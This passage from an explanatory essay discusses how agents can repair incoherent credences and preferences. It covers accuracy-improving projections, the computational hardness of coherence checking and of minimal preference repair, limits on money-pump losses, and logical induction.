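Moving to credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.4 in no rain lowers the error by 0.02 whether or not it rains. Moving to 0.7 and 0.3 lowers the error if it rains but raises it otherwise, and moving to 0.5 and 0.5 does the opposite. If the two credences sum to 1, any credence in rain between about 0.588 and 0.608 guarantees some improvement, but 0.6 guarantees the most.

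A simple piece of geometry explains this:

1. Plot the agent's credence in rain on one axis and its credence in no rain on the other. The truth is at (1, 0) if it rains and at (0, 1) if it does not.
2. The coherent credences are the weighted averages of these two points, so they lie on the straight line between them.
3. The closest point on that line to (0.7, 0.5) is (0.6, 0.4), and the path from one to the other meets the line at a right angle.
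4. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from (0.7, 0.5) to either end of the line is therefore the squared distance from (0.6, 0.4) to that end, plus the square of the distance moved, which is 0.02. These squared distances are the errors in the table.

Mathematicians call this move a projection. With more claims, the coherent credences form a solid shape instead of a line. Projecting onto that shape lowers the squared error in every outcome by at least the square of the distance moved.

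Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, prove that under any continuous proper scoring rule, every incoherent set of credences has a coherent rival with a lower penalty in every outcome. If a set is coherent, no other set does at least as well in every outcome. A scoring rule is a penalty for inaccuracy, and it is proper if forecasters expect the lowest penalty only when they state their real credences. Squared error meets this condition. Absolute error does not, because someone with a credence of 0.6 expects an error of 0.48 if they report it honestly, but 0.47 if they report 0.65.

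The choice of scoring rule can affect the repair. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) gives conditions under which a given measure of distance selects exactly one nearest coherent set of credences, but another measure may select a different set. If the penalty for each claim is minus the logarithm of the probability the agent gave to the truth, the closest coherent credences to 0.7 in a claim and 0.5 in its negation are about 0.604 and 0.396.

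A repair that is guaranteed to help is not always the best one. If the 0.7 came from a reliable weather service and the 0.5 was a hasty guess, it makes sense to trust the 0.7. Lowering the 0.5 to 0.3 would then give an expected error of 0.42, compared with 0.44 for projecting to 0.6 and 0.4. Projection suits an agent that has no idea which of its credences is mistaken, but an agent that knows something about their sources needs a ranking like entrenchment.

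Local repair is also safer for credences than for preferences. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* proves that projecting onto only some of the constraints still lowers squared error in every outcome, even if the repair creates a new inconsistency. Suppose the agent also has a credence of 0.65 in rain with strong wind. After it lowers its credence in rain from 0.7 to 0.6, it is more confident of windy rain than of rain. Moving both to 0.625 fixes this and lowers the error again, but the credences in rain and no rain now add up to 1.025.

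If the agent keeps alternating between the two repairs, its credences settle at about 0.617 for rain, 0.383 for no rain and 0.617 for windy rain. In this case, projecting all three at once gives the same answer. The repairs cannot bring the agent back to credences it has already revised, because each repair lowers the agent's error whatever the weather turns out to be.

### Becoming partly coherent

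An agent may not have time to become fully coherent. *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters* (2017), by Glauber De Bona and Julia Staffel, shows that certain ways of becoming less incoherent always improve accuracy. For example, an agent might have credence 0.7 that it will rain and 0.5 that it won't, and a full repair would lower these to 0.6 and 0.4. Moving only halfway, to 0.65 and 0.45, reduces the agent's error by 0.015 whether or not it rains, which is three-quarters of the benefit of the full repair. It also reduces the agent's exploitability from 0.10 to 0.05.

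A repair's effect on accuracy depends on its direction. If the agent instead moves halfway towards credences of 0.7 and 0.3, it ends up at 0.7 and 0.4. Its exploitability is again 0.05, but its error on a dry day rises from 0.74 to 0.85. A bookmaker's profits therefore measure how incoherent the agent is, but not whether a repair has made its beliefs more accurate.

Staffel makes a similar case in her book *Unsettled Thoughts*. According to Konek's *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value*, Staffel shows that an incoherent agent can always nudge its credences towards coherence in a way that guarantees greater accuracy and leaves them less open to Dutch books. Konek thinks her argument needs a small adjustment.

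A partly repaired agent also has to learn from new evidence, but the standard rule, conditionalization, applies only to agents that start out coherent. *Updating Incoherent Credences* (De Bona and Staffel, 2021) extends one of the main arguments for conditionalization, which concerns bets made before and after the evidence arrives. The resulting standard for update plans applies to both coherent and incoherent agents.

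### Does the agent have a reason to repair its preferences?

An agent that wants accurate credences has a good reason to repair them. It is less obvious that an agent with inconsistent preferences has a reason to repair those. In her AI Impacts essay on goal-directed behaviour, Katja Grace assumes for the sake of argument that it does. But she is not sure that a truly incoherent agent should, by its own standards, want to reform, or that there is a well-defined right way for it to do so.

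An agent might value an apple at exactly $1 and also at exactly $2. It would then buy an apple for $2 and sell it for $1, losing a dollar through trades it considers fair. If it followed its preferences to their conclusions, it would have to regard $1 and $2 as equally good. If it also valued a loaf of bread at $2, it would have to regard the loaf as worth one apple and as worth two. The agent could justify almost any valuation, including placing little value on coherence.

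Real agents do not follow their preferences that far. Like someone with an inconsistent belief base, this agent can go on making sensible decisions about bread. It can also notice that after the two trades it has the same goods and less money. But it sees this as a loss only because it prefers more money, and that preference is one of those in conflict. The agent could decide that its views about apples matter more, and stop minding the lost dollar. It would still be incoherent, but it would no longer see anything to fix.

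This objection is less of a problem when the agent acts for someone else. In an example from the AI Impacts essay, an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, and later accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for less than the original $5 would have bought, and so has a reason to want the program changed, however the program itself evaluates the result. The user can also help choose the repair. The upgrade makes sense only if the morning classes are worth at least $2 a week, and the discount only if morning access, classes included, is worth at most $1. A user who never gets up before ten can tell the program that the $2 valuation is wrong.

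Grace expects that agents that reform themselves will usually end up much as they were, only less conflicted. For example, an agent that is indifferent to trading anywhere from 10 to 15 blue balls for a red one will probably settle on about 12. This is plausible when valuations differ only in degree, because the agent can choose a value between them. But a preference cycle has no midpoint, and as the example with A, B, C and D showed, one reasonable repair can rank an option first while another ranks it last.

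A related objection is that repairing a preference means giving up something the agent cares about. A coffee drinker might prefer one lump of sugar to two, and two to three, for health, but three to one for taste. Giving up the preference for three over one leaves the drinker with one lump and a less enjoyable cup. Giving up two over three leaves them with three lumps, and giving up one over two leaves them with two, though in either case one lump fewer would taste the same and be healthier. If each trade costs a penny and the drinker meets a money-pumping trader once a year, they lose three pence a year, and may reasonably consider that a smaller loss than any of these.

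## How hard is coherence to compute, and is local repair easier?

Both designs take computing time, and an agent may not have enough to become fully coherent. A method is fast, or runs in polynomial time, if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as n², rather than doubling with each added item, as 2ⁿ does. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems, including many in scheduling and circuit design, for which nobody has found one. NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, so many instances of an NP-hard problem may still be easy.

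### Checking credences

To test whether an agent's credences are coherent, a program looks for a probability distribution that matches them. A possible world settles every claim as true or false. Let wⱼ be the probability of world j, and let Mᵢⱼ again be 1 if claim i is true in that world and 0 otherwise. Credences p₁, …, pₙ are coherent if and only if some set of probabilities satisfies

wⱼ ≥ 0 for every world j, Σⱼ wⱼ = 1, and Σⱼ Mᵢⱼwⱼ = pᵢ for every claim i.

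This is a linear program, and software can solve it in time polynomial in the number of worlds. But n claims can produce 2ⁿ worlds, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰ for 100 claims.

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* credits a 1988 paper by Georgakopoulos and colleagues with showing that the general problem is NP-complete, meaning that it is NP-hard and that a "yes" answer has a short proof. If 100 credences are coherent, some matching distribution uses at most 101 worlds, because the linear program has only 101 equations. Checking the sums is quick given those worlds and their probabilities, but finding them is hard. The problem is hard even when an agent is certain of every claim. Its credences are then coherent only if all the claims can be true together, and for claims built from "and", "or" and "not", deciding this is the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete.

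Someone who is only testing an agent can avoid the problem by choosing the questions. Andrews suggests starting with a list of mutually exclusive possibilities and building the claims from them. Eight possibilities for tomorrow's weather give 254 claims that are neither certain nor impossible, but the linear program still has only eight worlds. An agent in operation cannot choose which claims it encounters.

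Global enforcement avoids the test by storing credences in a form that is coherent from the start. A common choice is a Bayesian network, which lists each claim's probability given the few claims that directly influence it. If each of 30 claims depends on at most three others, the network needs at most 240 numbers instead of more than a billion. But the agent has to calculate any credence the network does not list, which is also NP-hard, even to approximate.

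Even a rough estimate of a probability in a Bayesian network can be hard to compute. Suppose 100 switches control a lamp through simple logic gates, and nobody knows whether any setting of the switches lights it. Finding out is a satisfiability problem. A designer can write a small Bayesian network in which a fair coin sets each switch and one more fair coin selects a test. If the last coin lands heads, the test passes when the lamp lights, and if it lands tails, the test passes when every switch is off. The designer then asks the agent how likely it is that the last coin landed heads, given that the test passed. If no setting lights the lamp, the answer is 0. If m settings light it, the answer is m/(m + 1), which is at least one half. An estimate within 0.2 of the true value would therefore show whether any setting lights the lamp. Simulating the network does not help when few settings light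 the lamp, because a random setting would almost never pass either test.

### Checking a few claims at a time

Under reactive repair, an agent needs to check only the claims involved in the bets it meets. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* proves that for any fixed k, a program can check every group of at most k related claims in polynomial time. A pair might consist of a claim and its negation, and a triple of two claims and their conjunction. The work grows quickly with the size of the group, as these upper limits for 100 claims show:

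| Claims in each group | Number of groups | Possible worlds per group |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,950 | 4 |
| 3 | 161,700 | 8 |
| 5 | About 75 million | 32 |
| 10 | About 17 trillion | 1,024 |
| 100 | 1 | About 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

Checking pairs missed the inconsistency in the three-horse race, and checking larger groups can miss even larger inconsistencies. Suppose exactly one of a lottery's 100 tickets will win, and an agent has a credence of 1/3 in each. Any three of these credences are coherent, since they add up to 1, so all 161,700 triples pass the check. But if the agent bought a bet on every ticket that returns $1 if the ticket wins, at prices matching its credences, it would pay $33.33 and get back $1. Checking groups of four would reveal this inconsistency, but an agent with a credence of 1/4 in each ticket would pass that check and still pay $25 for bets that return $1.

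A designer who knows that one ticket must win can instead check that all 100 credences add up to 1, which takes 99 additions. Checking groups that follow the known structure of the claims is therefore better than checking every group of a fixed size.

Checking an arbitrary list of credences for coherence is NP-complete, so as far as anyone knows, no fast method works for every list. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* goes too far in concluding from this that any agent with limited computing power can be coherent only up to some group size. An agent that is certain of one complete description of the world is fully coherent without checking anything, though it will probably be wrong about a great deal.

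### Dropping the fewest preferences

Finding a preference cycle is fast. A program can do it in three steps:

1. Set aside any option to which the agent prefers none of the others.
2. Repeat this with the options that are left. If none remain at the end, there is no cycle.
3. If the program gets stuck, every remaining option has another that the agent prefers to it. Start with any of them and keep moving to a preferred one. The path must eventually return to an option it has already visited, which completes a cycle.

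An agent with 1,000 options and a preference between every two has 499,500 preferences, which an ordinary computer can examine in less than a second.

Finding the smallest set of preferences whose removal breaks every cycle is much harder. This is the minimum feedback arc set problem, which Richard Karp included in his 1972 list of NP-complete problems. One way to solve it is to find the ranking that disagrees with the fewest preferences, then drop those preferences. But 30 options have about 2.7 × 10³² possible rankings. A faster method finds the best ranking for each subset of the options, building on the answers for smaller subsets. It has to process about a billion subsets for 30 options and about 10¹⁸ for 60.

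An agent with only a few cycles may still be easy to repair. Two options have to be considered together only if one chain of preferences leads from the first to the second and another leads back. A program can split the options into groups connected in this way and find the smallest repair for each group separately. Combining these repairs gives the smallest repair overall. If an agent's 1,000 options contain just one such group, with 12 options, the program only has to solve a 12-option problem. Reactive repair can therefore be both local and optimal if it examines the whole group containing an exposed cycle.

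When a tangle is too large to solve exactly, the agent has to approximate. How good the approximation can be depends on whether the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that it has a preference between every two options. If they are, the problem is the same as ranking the players in a tournament with as few upsets as possible, as Bai (2025) notes in *An Almost Quadratic Vertex Kernel for Subset Feedback Arc Set in Tournaments*. The exact problem is still NP-hard, but Kenyon-Mathieu and Schudy found an approximation scheme in 2007. For any chosen margin, such as 1%, it provides a polynomial-time method that drops at most 1% more preferences than necessary, although the running time rises steeply as the margin shrinks.

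If the preferences have strengths, the scheme works only when their strength has a fixed upper limit, according to *Kernels for Feedback Arc Set In Tournaments* (2009). Otherwise, some preferences could be so weak compared with others that they would hardly count, and the agent would be in much the same position as one with preferential gaps.

Until recently, the limits on approximation for an agent with gaps depended on the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. It concerns puzzles in which each rule links two unknowns and, for any value of one, allows exactly one value of the other. Khot conjectured that it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles where nearly all the rules can hold at once from puzzles where almost none can. That would make even a poor approximation extremely hard to find, as Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof*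 (2026) explains.

An agent can keep at least half of its preferences by writing down any ranking and then using either that ranking or its reverse, whichever agrees with more of them. Guruswami, Manokaran and Raghavendra proved in *Beating the Random Ordering is Hard* that no polynomial-time method can guarantee a noticeably better result if the Unique Games Conjecture is true and P ≠ NP. Under these assumptions, even when dropping 1% of an agent's preferences would break every cycle, no polynomial-time method can always keep more than 51%.

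In the worst cases, a fast program may therefore drop 49 times as many preferences as necessary. Replacing 1% with 0.1% in the same argument gives a factor of 499, and smaller percentages increase the factor without limit. *Parameterized Complexity Classification for Interval Constraints* (2023) states that, under the conjecture, getting within any constant factor of the smallest repair is NP-hard. Guruswami, Håstad and colleagues (2011), in a longer version of *Beating the Random Ordering Is Hard*, extended the original result to other rules about order, such as "B comes somewhere between A and C". A random ranking satisfies a third of such rules on average, and under the conjecture no fast method can guarantee a noticeably larger share.

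In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the unique games conjecture. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, notes that it came with a certificate for Lean, a program that checks proofs. So the results about rankings no longer depend on an unproved assumption. Earlier proofs that did not use the conjecture left much more room for a good approximation, because they ruled out only methods that always keep more than about 14/15 of the largest possible number of preferences.

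An agent can be unexploitable without filling its preferential gaps, but the gaps can make its cycles harder to repair well. When an agent compares every pair of options, its preferences provide a lot of evidence about where each option belongs in a ranking. Ranking the options by how many others they beat then contradicts at most a fixed multiple of the number of preferences that the best ranking contradicts. With many gaps, there may be too little evidence for any fast method to find a good ranking.

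### A better rule for one cycle at a time

The earlier example with two cycles through A and B showed that repairing each cycle separately can remove more total preference strength than the smallest repair. The gap can be much larger with more cycles. Suppose an agent prefers A to B with a strength of 1.5, B to each of 100 other options with a strength of 3, and each of those options to A with a strength of 1. Repairing the 100 cycles separately would remove the weakest preference from each, for a total strength of 100. Dropping the preference for A over B would break all 100 cycles and remove a strength of only 1.5.

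The agent can do better without searching all its preferences by using the local ratio technique from computer science. When a trader exposes a cycle, the agent subtracts the strength of the weakest preference in the cycle from every preference in it, and drops any whose strength reaches zero. In the first cycle here, this reduces the strength of A over B from 1.5 to 0.5, and the agent drops the preference for the first of the other options over A. In the second cycle, A over B is the weakest preference, so the agent drops it, which breaks all the remaining cycles. The agent can then restore the first preference it dropped without creating a cycle, so the only preference it loses is A over B, which had an original strength of 1.5.

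If no exposed cycle has more than three preferences, an agent using this method drops at most three times as much strength as the smallest repair would. Any repair must drop at least one preference from each cycle, so each time the method subtracts d from every preference in a cycle, this accounts for at least d of the strength that the smallest repair drops. In a cycle of three preferences, the method subtracts 3d in total, which gives the factor of three. The factor grows with the length of the cycles, so the guarantee does not conflict with the hardness results.

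### Testing a shopper's choices

Economists meet the same contrast between finding an inconsistency and measuring it when they test whether a shopper's purchases fit a utility function. Suppose someone makes these two shopping trips:

| Trip | Price of an apple | Price of a loaf | Basket bought | Cost | Cost of the other trip's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 | $2 | 2 apples, 4 loaves | $10 | $8 |
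| 2 | $2 | $1 | 4 apples, 2 loaves | $10 | $8 |

A shopper who buys one basket when another costs no more reveals a preference for the first. These preferences can form a chain, with the first basket preferred to the second, the second to the third, and so on. The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) requires that if a chain leads from basket X to basket Y, then X must have cost at least as much as Y on the trip when the shopper bought Y. For example, a shopper violates GARP if, on each of two trips, the basket bought on the other trip would have cost less.

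Andrews describes the economist Sydney Afriat's theorem that purchases satisfy GARP if and only if some utility function that always rises with more goods accounts for all of them. Testing for GARP is fast. For 100 trips, a program makes about 10,000 comparisons, then takes about a million steps to find all the chains.

Some measures of how badly a shopper violates GARP are also fast to compute. Afriat's efficiency index is the largest fraction e for which the purchases satisfy GARP when a basket counts as affordable only if it cost at most e times what the shopper spent. In the example it is 0.8, as though the shopper had wasted up to 20% of the budget. A program can find the index to within 0.001 with ten GARP tests, each halving the range of possible values. But Andrews points out that the index can equal 1 even when the purchases violate GARP, if one basket cost exactly as much as another.

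Money pump indices avoid this flaw by measuring how much a trader could make from the violations. A trader who bought each basket in the example at the other trip's prices, then sold it to the shopper at the prices the shopper actually paid, would make $4 on $20 of sales. With more trips, there can be far more cycles. If 20 trips all conflicted with one another, there would be more than 100 quadrillion. Calculating the average loss over all the cycles is NP-hard, but fast methods can find the cycle with the largest percentage loss. Finding the smallest number of trips to discard so that the rest satisfy GARP is also NP-hard.

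### Revising logical beliefs

Beliefs that an agent simply accepts or rejects can be even harder to revise than credences. Suppose an agent believes that 20 cafés, each in a different city, open on every public holiday, and that each city's calendar correctly lists Monday as a holiday. It then learns that all 20 cafés are closed on Monday. For each café, the agent can give up either belief, which leaves more than a million possible sets of remaining beliefs.

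A cautious agent would accept only what follows from every one of these sets. But even checking what follows from a single set can be as hard as satisfiability. For several standard methods of revision, deciding whether a claim survives is among the hardest problems at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, which most computer scientists think is harder than NP. Even a machine that could answer any NP question in one step probably could not solve these problems in polynomial time.

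The problem is much easier if the designer ranks the beliefs by entrenchment beforehand, without ties, because the agent then doesn't have to search during operation. It can go through the 40 old beliefs in that order, as in Haret and Wallner's procedure for preferences, with only 40 consistency checks. Each check is also fast if every belief is a simple rule, such as "if it is a public holiday, the café is open".

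### Local Inconsistency Resolution

*Local Inconsistency Resolution* (Samiei, Shakerinava and colleagues, 2026) describes an algorithm that repairs probabilities a few at a time. The agent's beliefs are represented as tables, each giving the probabilities of one variable, often given the value of another. Unlike the tables in a Bayesian network, these can conflict. The algorithm measures the conflict by finding the probability distribution that best fits all the tables and adding up how far that distribution is from each one. The total is zero only if some distribution fits every table exactly. Calculating this total is NP-hard in general, but takes polynomial time if the links between the variables nearly form a tree.

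The algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Choose what to attend to, by giving each table a weight. A weight of zero means that the algorithm ignores the table for now.
2. Choose what may change, and how easily. An agent might protect its direct observations completely.
3. Calculate the inconsistency among the tables it is attending to.
4. Adjust the tables that may change in the direction that reduces this inconsistency fastest, then return to step 1.

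The agent's credences of 0.7 in rain and 0.5 in no rain can be treated as two tables that give rain probabilities of 0.7 and 0.5. The best-fitting distribution gives rain a probability of about 0.604, and the inconsistency is about 0.043. If both tables may change, they meet somewhere in between. If the 0.7 came from a trusted weather service and must stay fixed, the 0.5 rises to 0.7. The second step, choosing which tables may change, therefore plays a similar role to an entrenchment ranking.

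Restricting what may change saves time and can also rule out bad repairs. Samiei and colleagues point out that an agent whose beliefs conflict with what it wants could remove the conflict by changing its action, its preferences or its beliefs about the world. Changing its beliefs for this reason would be wishful thinking, and could cause more inconsistency later.

Samiei and colleagues tested the algorithm on four randomly generated collections with four to seven variables and three to six tables. They compared attending to every table in each round, which is the global approach, with two local ones. After 20 rounds, the average results were:

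| Tables attended to in each round | Inconsistency removed | Change in the best-fitting distribution |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 99.23% | 0.39 |
| Those connected to one random variable | 99.37% | 0.32 |
| A random half | 72.19% | 0.26 |

The last column gives the largest change in the probability of any event. This matters because an agent could remove all inconsistency by making every outcome equally likely, but it would lose what it knew. These figures are less reliable than those for inconsistency because, according to the paper's text, the one-variable approach causes the most change, while in its table attending to everything causes more.

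The local approach that focused on one variable matched the global one, probably because tables in these collections conflict mainly when several of them give probabilities for the same variable. Considering everything around that variable includes both sides of a conflict, while a random half of the tables may include only one. However, seven variables with at most three values each have at most 2,187 combinations, so a global calculation is easy at this size. The experiments are evidence that a well-chosen local focus can work as well as a global one, but not that it would do so in a collection too large for the global approach.

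Samiei and colleagues also warn that "fixing one inconsistency can easily create others out of view". This happened in the earlier example of rain and windy rain, but each projection there was still guaranteed to improve accuracy. Local Inconsistency Resolution has no such general guarantee, and Samiei and colleagues leave open the conditions under which its adjustments converge.

### Designing for limited computing time

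These results make somewhat more concrete Omohundro's condition that an AI would remove all its vulnerabilities only if this did not take too many resources. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, argue that perfect rationality is the wrong goal for a designer, because choosing an action takes time and the world changes in the meantime. Their example is a chess program that would always find the right move but might take 10⁵⁰ times too long.

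Russell and Subramanian propose that designers instead look for the program that performs best on a given machine in a given environment. By this standard, an agent that misses a profitable trade while checking its credences may be worse than one that trades at once and occasionally loses 20 cents. They show how to find the best program for a simple class of machines that work under time pressure, using the example of an automated mail sorter. Because the best program depends partly on the environment, a designer choosing between global enforcement and reactive repair would need to know how often traders are likely to expose an inconsistency and how much the agent would lose before repairing it.

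## Can repair during operation limit the total loss?

If an agent repairs its preferences only after losing money, its designer needs some assurance that the losses will stop. For preference cycles, a counting argument can provide it. Suppose an agent has a preference between every two of n options, trades only for something it prefers, and pays at most f per trade. Suppose also that whenever it returns to an option it held before, it permanently drops one preference from the cycle it just completed.

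1. The agent starts with n(n − 1)/2 preferences. Draw the options as points and each preference as a line joining two of them.
2. Removing one line from a closed loop never splits the drawing in two, because the rest of the loop still joins the ends of the missing line.
3. It takes at least n − 1 lines to hold n points together. The agent can therefore make at most n(n − 1)/2 − (n − 1) repairs.
4. After n trades the agent has held n + 1 options, counting the one it started with, so at least one must be a repeat. Each repair therefore comes after at most n trades.

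With ten options and a fee of $1, this allows 45 − 9 = 36 repairs and a total loss of at most $360.

| Options | Most repairs | Most the agent can lose at $1 a trade |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | $3 |
| 5 | 6 | $30 |
| 10 | 36 | $360 |
| 20 | 171 | $3,420 |
| 100 | 4,851 | $485,100 |

An agent with ten options could need all 36 repairs, but it would lose less than $360 because not every cycle can include all ten options. After the last repair, it might pay for up to nine more trades, each for an option it prefers, and it would never return to one it had traded away. The number of traders doesn't matter, since none of them can exploit a preference the agent has dropped. The argument does not work for an agent that reverses preferences instead of dropping them, because a reversal can create a new cycle.

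### When the limit fails

Dropping a preference leaves a preferential gap, and the limit assumes that the agent never trades across one. Suppose the agent from the opening example drops its preference for A over B. It will no longer pay to swap B for A, but it might make the swap for free. A trader could then give it A for B, charge $1 to swap A for C and another $1 to swap C for B, and start again. The agent would lose $2 a round although its preferences no longer contain a cycle. The rule against accepting anything worse than an option already given up would prevent this.

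New options raise the limit. An eleventh option increases it from $360 to $495, and an agent that keeps meeting new products has no fixed limit. Describing the options more finely also raises the limit. If the agent distinguishes an umbrella on a dry day from an umbrella on a wet day, and does the same for nine other goods, it has 20 options and could lose up to $3,420.

Drifting preferences can cost an agent money without forming a cycle. An agent that prefers A one month and B the next may pay $1 every month to swap them, although its preferences are consistent at any one time. The designer could restore a limit on the total loss by having the agent drop a preference every time it returns to an earlier holding with less money. But the agent would then lose preferences that had changed for good reasons.

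Restoring a dropped preference is safe if the agent first checks that it forms no cycle with the preferences the agent still has. Dropping other preferences later cannot create a cycle, so the restored preference will not need repair again unless the agent acquires new preferences. An agent with three options that automatically restored every dropped preference after a month, without this check, could lose $3 a month indefinitely.

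The limit also can't be lower than the largest fee, which can exceed $1 million in Gustafsson and Rabinowicz's pump. A designer can cap the fee, but an agent that may never pay more than $1 per trade can't buy a $2 coffee that is worth $5 to it. The count also leaves out losses that never bring the agent back to an earlier holding, such as those of an agent with Allais's preferences.

A similar argument applies to credences. Suppose an agent has credences in ten fixed claims and repairs them by projection whenever a bookmaker with a total stake of $1 makes a guaranteed profit of at least 5 cents. Each projection lowers the agent's squared error by at least the square of that profit. The squared error on ten claims is always between 0 and 10, so the squares of the guaranteed losses add up to at most 10. Since each loss is at least $0.05, the losses total at most 10/0.05, or $200. But a bookmaker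 who took 4 cents at a time would never trigger a repair and could continue indefinitely, and misleading evidence could raise the agent's error again and allow further losses.

### Credences about logic and mathematics

The $200 limit assumes a short list of claims and an agent that knows which combinations of them are possible. No agent knows this for every claim in mathematics. Consider the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If it is true, it follows from basic arithmetic, so a coherent agent must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. An agent that has not calculated the digit and gives the claim a credence of 0.1 can lose money to anyone who has calculated it.

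*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposed a weaker standard that a computer program can meet. *Math for AI safety* (2026) still presents it as one answer to how an agent should assign probabilities to statements it has neither proved nor disproved.

A logical inductor is a program that publishes updated prices for mathematical sentences every day. The price of a sentence is the program's credence in it, and a share in the sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Meanwhile, a slower program proves theorems and adds them to a list.

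A trader is a program that issues orders to buy and sell shares at the day's prices. It is efficient if its running time on day n is polynomial in n. Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's holdings each day under every assignment of true and false to the sentences that is consistent with the theorems listed so far. A trader exploits the prices if the value of its holdings has a lower bound but no upper bound across all these assignments and all days. Prices satisfy the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader exploits them.

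For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at $0.50 forever. A trader that bought one share a day would risk a few dollars until the theorem appeared on the list, and would then gain 50 cents a day indefinitely. A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody ever settles. Suppose the theorem-prover shows that at least one of two sentences is true but can never show which. If their prices are $0.20 and $0.30, ten shares of each cost $5 and will be worth at least $10.

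The criterion is weaker than immunity to Dutch books in two ways. It excludes traders whose strategies take too long to compute, and it permits finite gains. Prices that let a trader make $1 million and then nothing more would not violate it.

### How the algorithm sets its prices

Garrabrant and colleagues also constructed an algorithm that satisfies the criterion. It works by simulating traders and choosing prices that leave them almost nothing to gain:

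1. The algorithm goes through a list of all efficient traders and adds one more to its simulation each day. It runs copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and scales down any order that could lose more than the copy has left.
2. It adds up all the orders, giving the copy of trader k with a budget of b dollars a weight of 1/2ᵏ⁺ᵇ. Traders further down the list therefore have less influence.
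3. It searches for prices at which the combined orders cannot gain more than 1/2ⁿ dollars on day n, whichever sentences are true.

Suitable prices always exist because traders must change their orders gradually as prices change. Suppose an optimistic trader orders 0.7 − p shares of a sentence at price p, and a pessimistic one orders 2(0.4 − p), where a negative order is a sale. At a price of $0.50, the optimist buys 0.2 shares and the pessimist sells 0.2, so the orders cancel. If the sentence turns out to be true, the pessimist loses 10 cents to the optimist and has less money to influence later prices.

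With many sentences, suppose each price rises by the number of shares the traders want to buy and falls by the number they want to sell, but stays between $0 and $1. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this adjustment leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the traders together order nothing except perhaps shares to buy at $1 or sell at $0, and they cannot profit from either. The algorithm tries lists of fractions in turn until it finds prices close enough to these.

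Gradual orders also make it possible to price sentences about the prices themselves, such as "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents". If traders could switch abruptly from buying below 50 cents to selling at 50 cents, no price would balance their orders. Because their orders change gradually with the price, a balancing price exists, and the prices of successive sentences like this approach 50 cents. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) uses a fixed-point argument on a related problem to prove that a predictor can exist that consults an oracle whose answers depend on what the predictor itself would compute.

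The combined orders gain at most ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …, which never exceeds $1. The weighted losses of all the other copies total at most $2, so no single copy's weighted gain can exceed $3. If the kth trader on the list always risks less than b dollars, it can therefore make at most 3 × 2ᵏ⁺ᵇ dollars after it joins the simulation. The tenth trader could make at most $98,304 while risking less than $5, and the hundredth about 10³² dollars. Any outside trader with an efficient strategy is on the list, so the limit applies to real losses too. But each trader has its own limit and the list is infinite, so these limits do not cap the total loss to all traders.

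The algorithm combines features of both designs. Like reactive repair, it finds inconsistencies through the trades that exploit them. But it simulates those trades, much as a developer might train a model against artificial traders, and corrects its prices before publishing them.

### Convergence and coherence in the limit

Garrabrant and colleagues prove many consequences of the criterion. Two of them concern the long run:

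- Convergence: the price of every sentence approaches a fixed value as the number of days grows.
- Limit coherence: those final values form a probability distribution over all the ways of assigning true and false that are consistent with the axioms. Every theorem has a final price of $1, for example, and the final prices of two mutually exclusive sentences add up to the final price of "one or the other".

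The proof of convergence uses a trader that buys low and sells high. Suppose the price of a sentence never settled, but fell below $0.40 and rose above $0.60 infinitely often. The trader could buy one share whenever the price fell below $0.40 and sell it once the price rose above $0.60, making at least 20 cents each time. Because it would never own more than one share, it could make unlimited gains with limited risk. This contradicts the criterion, so the price must settle.

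In the full proof, the trader buys and sells gradually because abrupt orders are not allowed. The limit of one share is essential. A trader that bought 10 shares, then 100, then 1,000 might profit from every batch, but its possible losses would be unlimited, so it would not count as exploiting the prices.

The proof of limit coherence is similar. If the final price of "one or the other" were 10 cents too low, a trader could wait for the prices to settle, then each day buy one share in it and sell one share in each of the two sentences. That would earn about 10 cents a day forever.

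A logical inductor can also learn a pattern long before the theorem-prover confirms each case. For example, a program might always output 0, 1 or 2 but take longer to run on each new input. Once n is large enough, the inductor's price for the claim that the nth output will be 0, 1 or 2 is near $1 by day n, though the run that would prove it might take thousands of days more.

### What logical induction does not provide

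None of these theorems guarantees coherence on any particular day. Limit coherence alone would allow a reasoner to price two contradictory claims at $1 each until it worked out which was true. Other theorems show that logical inductors learn to price logically related claims consistently before then, but only with errors that shrink at an unknown rate.

In general, nobody can calculate how quickly the price of a provable sentence approaches $1. Suppose a program could compute, for any sentence and any margin, a day after which the price would stay within that margin of $1 if the sentence were provable. The final price of an unprovable sentence is always below $1, so for a small enough margin, its price would be outside the margin at some point after the computed day. By checking for this while also searching for a proof, the program could decide whether any sentence was provable. Logicians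 have shown that no program can do this for theories that include ordinary arithmetic.

The problem extends beyond logical induction. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, show that no program can compute probabilities for all sentences of arithmetic in a way that respects what is provable. At best, a program can produce estimates that approach such probabilities, without indicating at any stage how close the latest estimate is or whether it is too high or too low. Statisticians also rely on long-run results, but they usually know how fast their estimates improve as the sample grows, as Mercier and colleagues point out.

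Speed is another weakness. Garrabrant and colleagues did not design their algorithm for practical use, and call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) says that the theory gives no usable estimate of how much computation a reasoner would need for a given task.

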